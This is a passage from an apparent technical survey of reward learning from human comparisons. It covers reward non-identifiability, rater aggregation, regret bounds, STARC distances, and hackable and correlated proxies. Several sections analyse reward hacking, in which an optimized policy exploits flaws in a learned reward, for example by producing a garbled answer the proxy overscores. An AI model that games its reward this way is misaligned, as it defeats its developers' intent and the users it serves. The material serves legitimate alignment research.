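| Indifferent | 0 | They pick Q 57% of the time whatever the rewards are | Neither |
| Swayed by charm | −0.2 | They tend to pick the better answer, but charm adds 0.5 to Q's appeal | P |

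Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits also yields the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three degenerate pairs consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, which puts them among the simplest. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so a sensible pair is hardly simpler than its counterpart with the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that sensible pairs are much more complex than the degenerate ones because they must include the strength of each bias in each situation.

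A related post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains that the tie matters because rewards that predict the same behaviour can have very different consequences once an AI system maximizes them. By contrast, a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts is useless but harmless, because anyone who used it would make the right predictions.

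The usual reply is that a few modest assumptions break the tie, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some are needed. They call them *normative assumptions* because they cannot come from observation alone. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. Few people would object to assuming that raters respond to the reward and pick the better answer more often than not, and this rules out the anti-rational and indifferent readings in the table. It does not determine whether raters value charm or are distracted by it, and settling that requires assuming much of what their choices were supposed to show.

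Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more informative assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make mistakes because they use limited time and attention sensibly. If raters pick Q less often when they have longer to check it, this suggests that charm was a distraction. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version that treats biases as optimal for the environments in which humans evolved. They thought it extremely hard to apply, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Another approach is to first learn how people choose and then learn their rewards, but Skalse and Abate note that an empirical study of it met significant practical difficulties.

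Looking inside the person might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at poker with a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two exactly opposite rewards. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The steps of her reasoning would show which reward is right, if an observer could tell what the symbols in her head stand for.

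### What a rater would endorse on reflection

Once they notice their mistake, raters who picked Q might wish they had picked P. Several recent papers treat such considered judgements as more important than the original choices. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding, even when this works against their ultimate goals. *Position* (2026) proposes aligning AI with what people aspire to when they think about the kind of AI they want, for example one that is accurate rather than flattering.

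A model class can contain this reward if reflection leads to a definite result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reflection might do so when people's preferences change only because they learn more about the world or themselves. But preferences also change through drift, through adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or on purpose, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it. These changes don't make the preferences better informed. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that people who tried heroin would then act as if they wanted it, so an AI system might conclude that abstaining is a mistake. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences have layers with different time horizons, and that interaction with an AI system partly creates them. It is unclear which layer should have authority.

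The result may also depend on which arguments people hear. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. If hearing good arguments in a different order would lead the same person to a different view, that person has several reflective rewards, and a class could contain one without the others.

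If the true reward reflects what raters would choose after reflection, their quick choices are evidence about it only under an assumption about how reflection would change those choices. Developers can rely less on this assumption by giving raters more time, reference works and opposing arguments, and recording which choices they keep.

### What the designers intend

With P and Q, the designers care only about correctness. This determines the true reward, and any class that can score correctness alone contains it. Real intentions are vaguer. Designers may have no view on what counts as "helpful" in many cases until they see them. In such cases, several rewards fit the intention equally well.

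If the true reward is what the designers intend, raters' choices are evidence of it only to the extent that the raters apply the designers' standard. A rater's own taste for charm counts as an error, even if the rater would defend it after long reflection. A practical advantage is that designers can carefully label a sample of comparisons themselves and check whether the raters agree. But a reward that matches the designers' intention can still be bad for everyone else.

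The question hardly matters for some uses. Skalse and Abate point out that if inverse reinforcement learning is used only to imitate skilled behaviour, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator wanted, as long as it helps the imitation, but it does have to match if the purpose is to find out what the demonstrator wants.

### One reward for many people

Developers usually pool the choices of many raters. Suppose half the raters score answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, while the other half are indifferent. The raters with a preference pick A over B and B over C 88% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. The indifferent raters choose at random. The pooled rates are 69%, 69% and 74%. Under Bradley–Terry, two rates of 69% would require about 83% for A over C.

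Each rater follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and no two raters rank the answers in opposite orders. But around the loop from A to B to C and back, the log odds of their pooled choices add up to 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55 instead of zero, so no single reward fits. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study this effect in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

The average of the raters' rewards, 1, 0 and −1, is a natural candidate for the true reward. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry class contains this reward but pairs it with win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%, so the class is misspecified. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting rewards are 0.63, 0 and −0.63, which have the right order but smaller gaps. A choice model with two kinds of rater could contain the whole truth. But the data would be the same if the second half of the raters were not indifferent, but shared the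 others' opinions and clicked at random out of boredom. The average would then be 2, 0 and −2. Distinguishing indifference from inattention requires the same kind of assumption as distinguishing reward from irrationality.

Halpern and colleagues survey what a single fitted reward represents when raters disagree. With unlimited data and a separately fitted score for each answer, the reward ranks answers by Borda score, which is their average win rate in the comparison pool. The mathematics goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with strong support and strong opposition, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. Adding paraphrases of one answer to the pool also changes the averages and can change the ranking.

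A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by average reward, and we cannot tell from pooled choices when it does. Suppose 55% of choices favour P over Q. This could happen because every rater values P 0.2 more than Q, or because three quarters of raters value P 1 more than Q and the rest value Q 5 more than P. In the second case, the average reward of Q is 0.5 higher than that of P.

Halpern and colleagues report how much this can reduce average reward in the worst case. Suppose each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of η times the difference in reward. They divide the highest possible average reward by the average reward obtained. For large η, the worst-case ratio from always giving the Borda winner is between about η and a constant times η². Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues, keeps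 the ratio to about η/2. No method that gets one anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee a lower ratio.

If each rater makes only one comparison, a population of indifferent people produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of raters, under mild conditions on how rewards depend on the features of answers.

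A reward restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers against the unanimous view of the raters, according to a theorem by Halpern and colleagues. For example, suppose length is the only feature, and everyone prefers a 200-word answer to a 100-word one, and both to a 1,000-word one. The comparisons with the 1,000-word answer dominate the fit, so the weight on length is negative and the 100-word answer gets the highest score.

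Richer features can expose conflicts that no reward can resolve. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss into a part from these conflicts and a part from failing to distinguish answers. In the example above, a network that could not tell A from B would have only one win rate to match, about 72% against C. It could match that rate exactly, but it would score A and B the same. A network that distinguishes all three answers cannot match all their win rates, because they conflict. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

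None of this establishes which aggregate is right. The best-known argument for a weighted sum of individual utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. The theorem leaves the weights open, though Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones. Other rules can rank answers differently from a sum. If one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, the sums are equal, but multiplying people's utilities ranks the first answer higher.

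Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that before choosing a formula for aggregating judgements, one must know what the judgements are about. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. An average of their answers would measure their enjoyment correctly but omit the copyright holders' claims, which might justify a veto.

### Whether values take the form of a reward

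Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call approaches *preferentist* if they treat preferences as an adequate account of human values and aim to satisfy them. They object that preferences can be incomplete and can change, and that a reward added up step by step cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise, because the value of a step depends on what happened earlier. They also expect a reward learned from judgements about one kind of task to generalize badly to others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and quotes Arvan's much harsher verdict that alignment is a "quixotic and potentially dangerous fantasy" rather than a solvable engineering problem.

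Defenders of rewards can answer some of these objections. A language model's reward usually scores a whole answer given the whole conversation, so the score can depend on a promise made earlier. More generally, a utility function can score entire histories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such functions are too flexible to learn, because one that gives 1 to exactly what a person did and 0 to everything else would explain any behaviour. This is much like the rational decomposition that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

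When two options are incomparable, designers who would accept either lose little by ranking them arbitrarily. That works well for a system that has to pick one of two acceptable designs, but poorly for an assistant advising the person who might emigrate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant would help that person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

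Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do think a single reward can be appropriate for limited systems in narrow settings, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration off against another. For general assistants, they propose a different target, the standard of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should agree on. They would still use human judgements to teach this standard, so a network trained on those judgements might look much like a present-day reward model. But its true reward would be the agreed standard, and a rater's liking for charm would count in Q's favour only if the standard gave charm some weight.

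## What it takes for a learned reward to be adequate for decisions

Suppose the designers have settled what they intend. The next thing to ask is how much of the intended reward a policy trained on the learned one will lose. Write J\*(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the learned reward. The *regret* of π is

max J\* − J\*(π),

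where the maximum runs over the available policies.

Answer P is correct but curt, with an intended reward of 1, and answer Q is charming but contains a slip, with an intended reward of 0.8. A policy that always gives Q has a regret of 0.2. Whether that is a lot depends on the units, since multiplying the intended reward by ten would make the regret 2. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares regret with the range, the gap in J\* between the best and worst available policies. If P and Q are the only answers, the range is 0.2, and the regret of always giving Q equals the whole range. If the system could also produce a garbled string Z, worth 0, the range would be 1 and the regret would be a fifth of it.

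### Four requirements, from weak to strong

A learned reward can lead to low regret without equalling the intended one. One can ask any of the following of it, and each requirement is stricter than the one before:

- The policy that training produces has low regret.
- The learned and intended rewards have the same optimal policies.
- They put all policies in the same order.
- They put all policies in the same order in every environment.

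Suppose the learned reward is right about P and Q but scores Z at 5. The starting policy gives P and Q equally often, and Z about once in a million answers. Best-of-four sampling, a weak optimizer, draws four answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It gives P 94% of the time, Q 6% of the time and Z about four times in a million, so its regret is only about 0.01. But the optimal policy for this learned reward always gives Z, and its regret is 1.

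Now suppose the learned scores are 1, 0.2 and 0 for P, Q and Z. Always giving P is optimal under both rewards, and both rank the three answers in the same order. But they rank some policies differently, because a policy can mix answers. Always giving Q has an expected reward of 0.8 under the intended reward and 0.2 under the learned one, while tossing a coin between P and Z has an expected reward of 0.5 under both. If developers could not reach the optimal policy and used the learned reward to choose between these two, they would pick the coin toss, which is worse under the intended reward.

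Scores of 10, 8 and 0 avoid this problem because they are ten times the intended reward. They also meet the strictest requirement, since multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change any ordering in any environment. Other rewards can order policies the same way in one environment but differently in another. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a grid with a slippery floor. If it tries to move right, it moves one square right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and another gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both give the opposite values for steps to the left. Trying to move right gives an average of 1 under either reward, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, so the two rewards order all policies the same way on the slippery floor. On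 a dry floor, where the robot moves exactly as it chooses, the second reward favours going left, unlike the first.

### Changes that leave the ordering of policies alone

R(s, a, s′) denotes the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. Skalse and Abate prove that, when there are finitely many situations and actions, two rewards order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one reward into the other.

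*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every policy's expected return by that number too.

*Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from situation s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the situation. Over a sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, potential shaping just adds a constant for each prompt.

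The cancellation works only if the optimizer uses the same discount factor γ that was used to compute the added reward. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 100 at a halfway stop and 0 elsewhere. Entering the stop then adds 90 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 100, which discounts to 90. If the optimizer discounts at 0.8 instead, the later subtraction counts for only 80, so the detour gains a bonus of 10. A larger Φ at the stop would give a larger bonus, which could outweigh everything else in the reward.

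*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same under the environment's transition probabilities. The two rewards for the grid differ in this way, and changing the floor changes the average.

Without redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the ordering of policies under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions differ only by these two changes exactly when they rank all gambles over complete courses of events the same way. This condition is slightly stronger than ordering policies the same way in every environment. Suppose only one action in one situation ever gives any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads to outcome A and 0.5 if it leads to B, while the other gives 0.5 for A and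 1 for B. In any one environment, the action has a fixed average reward under each function, so the two differ there by at most a positive factor and order policies the same way, even though they rank A and B differently.

If only the optimal policies have to match, the learned reward can differ from the true reward in far more ways. It can score an inferior action much too low, or multiply the rewards for each prompt by a different positive number. These differences do no harm if the optimizer finds the optimal policy, but they can cause bad tradeoffs if it has to accept a lower score on some prompts to gain on others.

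### Measuring the distance between rewards

The Euclidean distance between the learned and intended rewards, each listed as a vector, is an obvious measure of error but a poor guide to behaviour. Learned rewards of 10, 8 and 0 order policies in the same way as intended rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, even though the distance between them is 11.5. If the intended rewards were 0.001, 0.0008 and 0, their negatives would be less than 0.003 away but would order policies in reverse.

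A better measure first removes the differences that do not affect the ordering of policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call their family of such measures STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version with three steps:

1. Consider all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution can produce from R, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
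2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), which removes the scale. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance lies between 0 and 1. For a single choice among P, Q and Z, the first step subtracts the average. The intended rewards become 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, with length 0.75, and dividing by the length gives 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. The same two steps turn learned scores of 1, 0.2 and 0 into 0.80, −0.27 and −0.53. Half the distance between the two results is 0.33.

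| Learned scores of P, Q and Z | Strictest requirement met | Euclidean distance from intended | STARC distance from intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | Same order in every environment | 11.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | Same optimal policies | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.8, 5 | Low regret with best-of-four | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| −1, −0.8, 0 | None | 2.6 | 1 |

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove two bounds for STARC. Suppose the learned reward scores policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁, so an optimizer might move from π₁ to π₂. The intended reward lost by that move is at most

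U × range × distance,

where U is a constant that can depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. There is also always some such move that loses at least L × range × distance, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small loss in the worst case. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

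Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it makes each possible transition, with later transitions counting less. Together these points form a solid with flat faces. A reward defines a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is the point furthest in that direction. STARC in effect measures the angle between two rewards' directions, after discarding any component along which policies cannot differ.

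Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, each with 32 situations and four actions, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. In a larger simulation of a robot arm, the distance had to be estimated by sampling. The estimated distance between a reward and a reshaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. For comparison, the estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71. The estimates did rank the test rewards in the expected order. Calculating any of these distances requires knowing the intended reward, so they help researchers analyse and compare learning methods in test environments but cannot certify a chatbot's reward model.

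STARC distance concerns the worst case over all policies, so a large distance does not prove that a reward is inadequate for a particular use. For example, the scores 1, 0.8 and 5 are almost as far from the intended reward as its exact negative is, but best-of-four sampling did well with them.

### A bound on regret

A simpler guarantee needs no special distance. Suppose that for every available policy the expected return under the learned reward is within ε of the expected return under the intended one. Let π̂ be optimal for the learned reward and π\* for the intended reward. Then

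J\*(π\*) ≤ Ĵ(π\*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J\*(π̂) + 2ε.

The outer inequalities use the assumption about errors, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the highest return under the learned reward. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove a version of this under weaker assumptions, as a step towards their main theorem. Only the errors for π̂ and π\* matter, and π̂ doesn't have to be optimal as long as it scores at least as high as π\* under the learned reward. If it scores δ lower, the same argument gives a bound of 2ε + δ.

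The factor of 2 is necessary. If the intended rewards of P and Q are 1 and 0.8 and the learned reward scores both at 0.9, it is wrong by only 0.1 about each, but an optimizer may break the tie in favour of Q and lose 0.2. Adding a constant to the learned reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal, so one may do either before applying the bound. This is why the bound can rely on numerical closeness even though such closeness is generally misleading. With intended rewards of 0.001, 0.0008 and 0, an error of 0.002 is small in absolute terms but twice the range of the rewards, so the bound is uninformative.

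Errors accumulate when a system acts over many steps. If the learned reward is within η of the intended one at every step, the returns differ by at most η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the return, and regret is then at most 2.

The most important assumption is that the error is small for *every* available policy. The scores 1, 0.8 and 5 have an average error of 0.000005 under the starting policy, which produces Z once in a million answers, but an average error of 5 under the policy that always gives Z. A low average error on test data therefore does not show that this assumption holds, unless the data cover the answers that the optimized policy will give.

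### The optimizer, the available policies and the environment

Whether a learned reward is adequate depends on how it is used. With the scores 1, 0.8 and 5, best-of-four sampling has almost no regret, but keeping the best of a million draws yields Z 63% of the time. If the developers instead penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, lowering the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the share of Z in the ideal policy's answers from 0.4% to 92%. Larger networks had a similar effect in the experiments of Pan and colleagues.

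Changing the set of policies can help as much as weakening the search. If a filter blocks garbled strings, Z is no longer available, so the same reward is adequate for any optimizer.

Even with a perfect optimizer, whether an error in the learned reward matters depends on the environment. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give an example with three places: a start, a halfway point and a goal. The reward is 0 at the start, −1 per step at the halfway point and large at the goal, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent can also stay at the halfway point forever. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1,000 and a round trip takes 100 steps on average, nearly all of them spent waiting at the start. Making round trips then earns 999/100 ≈ 10 per step, while staying at the halfway point earns −1, the worst possible result. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except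 at the halfway point, where it is 50. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 50 per step and round trips earn 1,050/100 = 10.5, so the optimal policy for the learned reward is the worst one for the intended reward. The same error would be harmless if round trips averaged fewer than 21 steps, because they would then earn more than 50 per step under the learned reward (105 if they took 10 steps).

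Van Roy argues that reward learning is prone to this kind of mistake because people comparing short clips favour the one that shows progress, even if progress has no value in itself. He thinks this explains a failure that Christiano and colleagues observed in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the trained player stalled at the top of a ladder on the way to a key.

Even a correct reward can lead to bad behaviour if developers train the policy in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. This is nearly always true when all policies are considered, so the paper studies when no policy can beat another by more than a tolerance ε in the simulator and also lose to it by more than ε in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's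 transition probabilities are off by at most 1%. A tolerance of 1 is then safe for horizons of up to 11 steps, where the horizon is 1/(1 − γ). At a horizon of 100 steps, the guaranteed tolerance is about 50, half the largest possible return.

### Hackable proxies

Developers can't easily predict which policies training will pass through, or whether it will suddenly find a much higher score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), therefore ask when *no* improvement in the learned reward could make things worse. They call the learned or hand-written reward a proxy. The proxy and the intended reward are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

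Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) and J\*(π) < J\*(π′).

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Unhackable rewards can still order policies differently, because two policies may tie under one reward and differ under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms. A set that scores higher under this proxy includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so the other set can at most match its value to the owner by including the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

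The proxy that ignores only the kitchen also fails once the robot may choose at random. It assigns 0.5 to cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else, and 0.4 to cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time. The owner values these at 0.5 and 1.4.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If a set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they order all its policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also include small variations. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an intuitive proof. At any policy, there is a direction of change that raises the proxy return fastest and one that raises the intended return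 fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they coincide at every policy, the two returns order the policies the same way.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that, for finite sets of policies, an intended reward has unhackable proxies with a different ordering. The theorem fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, a small gap that the 2026 paper corrects. For example, suppose the only policies are to give P, to give Q or to toss a coin between them. Under every reward, the coin toss ranks between the other two or all three are equal. A proxy therefore matches the intended order, reverses it or is useless because it treats all three as equal.

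The authors conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers cannot safely optimize them without limits. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to people's broader values. The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable better than it supports the warning against optimizing them, because it requires only one pair of policies in the wrong order, however slight the difference and however unlikely training is to find them. It also counts harmless cases, in which the proxy gives a low score to excellent behaviour. As the authors point out, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability does not mean hacking will happen. A looser definition could ignore small disagreements. If the returns under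 the two rewards never differ by more than ε, the rewards cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than ε.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as the language model before optimization. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward on the base policy's behaviour. This excludes absurd cases such as the negative of the intended reward. Optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if it earns less intended reward than the base policy did. The scores 1, 0.8 and 5 have a correlation of 0.999 with the intended reward under the base policy, which earns an intended reward of about 0.9. Fully optimizing these scores earns an intended reward of 0, so this is hacking despite the near-perfect correlation.

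Later papers differ on what "optimizing" means here. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition for the policy that is optimal for the proxy, which makes hackability a property of the reward in its environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies it to a policy that has been optimized for the proxy. Under that reading, best-of-four sampling does not hack the scores 1, 0.8 and 5. Both versions set a low standard, because a policy slightly better than the base policy passes even if its regret is large.

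Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in intended reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. They recommend using the χ² divergence instead of the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, and applying it to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that was very rare under the base policy much more heavily. If the frequency of Z rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.08 and the χ² divergence is about 100. In tests on traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a language model, penalties based on the situations reached led to more intended reward than penalties based on actions alone.

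### Intended behaviour without an intended reward

Regret is defined relative to an intended reward, and whether one exists is disputed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that if the designers can identify one policy they want, there is always a reward that makes it optimal. But that reward may add nothing to the description of the policy. If the designers instead have an ordering of policies in mind, there may be no reward that expresses it.

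Skalse, Howe and colleagues examine an environment with two places, which we can picture as rooms. At each step a robot chooses which room to be in next. It is equally likely to start in either room, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to the first room, always go to the second, stay put, and keep switching. Rewards for individual moves can express only 12 of the 24 ways to rank these policies without ties. Suppose the owner wants the robot to have a fixed home but doesn't mind which room it is. The owner then ranks the two "fixed home" policies, which always go to the same room, above staying put and switching. But for any reward on moves, the average return of the two "fixed home" policies equals three quarters of the return from staying put plus one quarter of the return from switching. The "fixed home" policies therefore can't both have higher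 returns than the other two, so no such reward gives the owner's ranking.

The owner can still watch the robot and see whether it has a fixed home. More generally, designers can judge a trained system's behaviour directly, for example by checking it against stated requirements or asking experts whether they would choose a different available system. "Adequate" then means that the behaviour passes these checks, and no one has to write down a true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues similarly advise developers to use reward learning to train a policy in a controlled setting and to validate it before deployment.

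Direct judgement has drawbacks. The judges may be swayed by charm, as the raters were, and they see only a sample of what the system does, so they may miss its rare, serious failures. Without a numerical reward, there is no ε to put into a bound. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues add that training a policy to evaluate a reward is expensive, and that if the policy is bad, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the optimizer was at fault. A favourable judgement also applies only to the policy the judges examined. If the developers optimize the same reward again with a stronger method, they need to judge the new policy afresh.

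## How a well-specified model can still lead to the wrong behaviour

Optimizing a fitted reward can lead to the wrong behaviour even when the model class contains both the intended reward and an accurate description of how people choose. Another reward in the class may fit the data equally well, the comparisons may be too few or may not cover the answers that matter, or training may fail to find the behaviour with the highest reward.

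### Rewards that fit the data equally well

Suppose that in every pair raters compare, one answer scores 1 point higher on both correctness and pleasantness. The raters care only about correctness and choose with logistic noise, so they pick that answer 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that allows any weights on the two qualities is well specified, because it includes the raters' true weights of 1 on correctness and 0 on pleasantness. But any two weights that add up to 1 also predict 73%. If fitting returns 0 on correctness and 1 on pleasantness, the learned reward ranks every pair in the data correctly, yet gives a higher score to a pleasant answer with a mistake than to a correct but curt one. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between these weights.

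Whether such an ambiguity does harm depends on what the developers do with the reward. Skalse and Abate state this as a condition. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce if observation went on forever, and let u(R) be whatever the developers want to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies u(R₁) = u(R₂).

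If two rewards produce identical data but require different results, any method that relies on the data alone must get at least one of them wrong. More sophisticated processing can't fix this, because anything computed from the data will be the same for both rewards.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't change if a constant is added to every score for that prompt, so they leave that constant undetermined. The constant doesn't affect which answer is picked as best, since scores of 1 and 0.8 for answers P and Q lead to the same pick as scores of −9 and −9.2. But a rule that sends every answer scoring below 0.5 to a human reviewer would let both answers through in the first case and send both to the reviewer in the second.

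Skalse and Abate work out how much about the reward the standard models of behaviour leave undetermined. Unlimited observation of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Neither change affects the ordering of policies, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the environment and discount factor stay the same. Optimal behaviour is less informative. Someone who always gives P might value P, Q and the garbled string Z at 1, 0.8 and 0, or at 1, 0 and 0.8. Both rewards make P the best answer, but if P became unavailable, the second would lead a system to give Z. If people may settle on one of several equally good actions, their behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal, because someone who always gives P may like Q just as much.

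The reassuring result for Boltzmann-rational people no longer holds once the environment changes. Suppose a person steers the robot on the slippery grid, where each move goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability, and the grid's edges join up so that no square is special. The person values any step to the right at 1 and any step to the left at −1. With β = 1, the person steers right 53% of the time, up 20%, down 20% and left 7%. The second reward for that grid gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for the left. It has the same averages, so it predicts the same percentages. On a dry floor, however, it makes the robot move left at every step, which is the worst the robot could do by the person's values.

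Even a slight change in the floor can make the robot go the wrong way. Suppose the robot now goes straight 34% of the time and in each diagonal direction 33% of the time. A reward of −299 for a straight step to the right and 151 for a diagonal one, again with signs reversed for the left, averages 1 on the original floor and therefore fits the person's behaviour perfectly. On the new floor, steering right averages 0.34 × (−299) + 0.66 × 151 = −2, so the robot goes left. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all, even in a single situation, the rewards that fit the original behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

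These theorems concern the worst reward that fits, but a learning algorithm favours some fitting rewards over others. One that favours small or simple rewards would not return −299 and 151. Skalse and Abate accept that such a preference can help. If the true reward is probably simple, and all the simple rewards that fit the data agree for the intended use, the algorithm will probably learn a suitable one. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption about what people value, which the data can't confirm.

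Better data are a more dependable remedy. Watching the person steer on a dry floor as well would rule out the second reward. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues showing that behaviour from several environments narrows the set of possible rewards. Asking the person to compare single steps would also work, since someone with the first reward doesn't care whether a step to the right is straight or diagonal. The theorems assume a correct model of the person, so the identification problem they describe is separate from misspecification.

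### Rare errors and the search for high scores

With a finite number of comparisons, a fitted reward can be wrong even if unlimited data would identify the right one. Suppose an answer has a true reward 1 lower than its rival's and appears in only one comparison. Under Bradley–Terry, it has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, and the network can score every answer independently, maximum likelihood sets no upper limit on its score, because raising the score always makes the observed win more probable. In practice, the score stays finite because training stops and similar answers share parameters, but it may still be far too high.

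How much damage such errors do depends on how hard the developers search for high scores. Take best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the starting policy. Let e(y) be the size of the error in the learned score of answer y, and let ē be its average under the starting policy. The answer kept, ŷ, is one of the n draws y₁, …, yₙ, so

e(ŷ) ≤ e(y₁) + e(y₂) + … + e(yₙ).

Each term on the right averages ē, so the average error of the answer kept is at most n × ē. The same bound applies to the intended reward lost by choosing on learned scores. If the truly best draw is some other answer y°, then ŷ can outscore it only if their combined errors are at least as large as the difference in intended reward. The loss is therefore at most e(ŷ) + e(y°), which averages at most n × ē.

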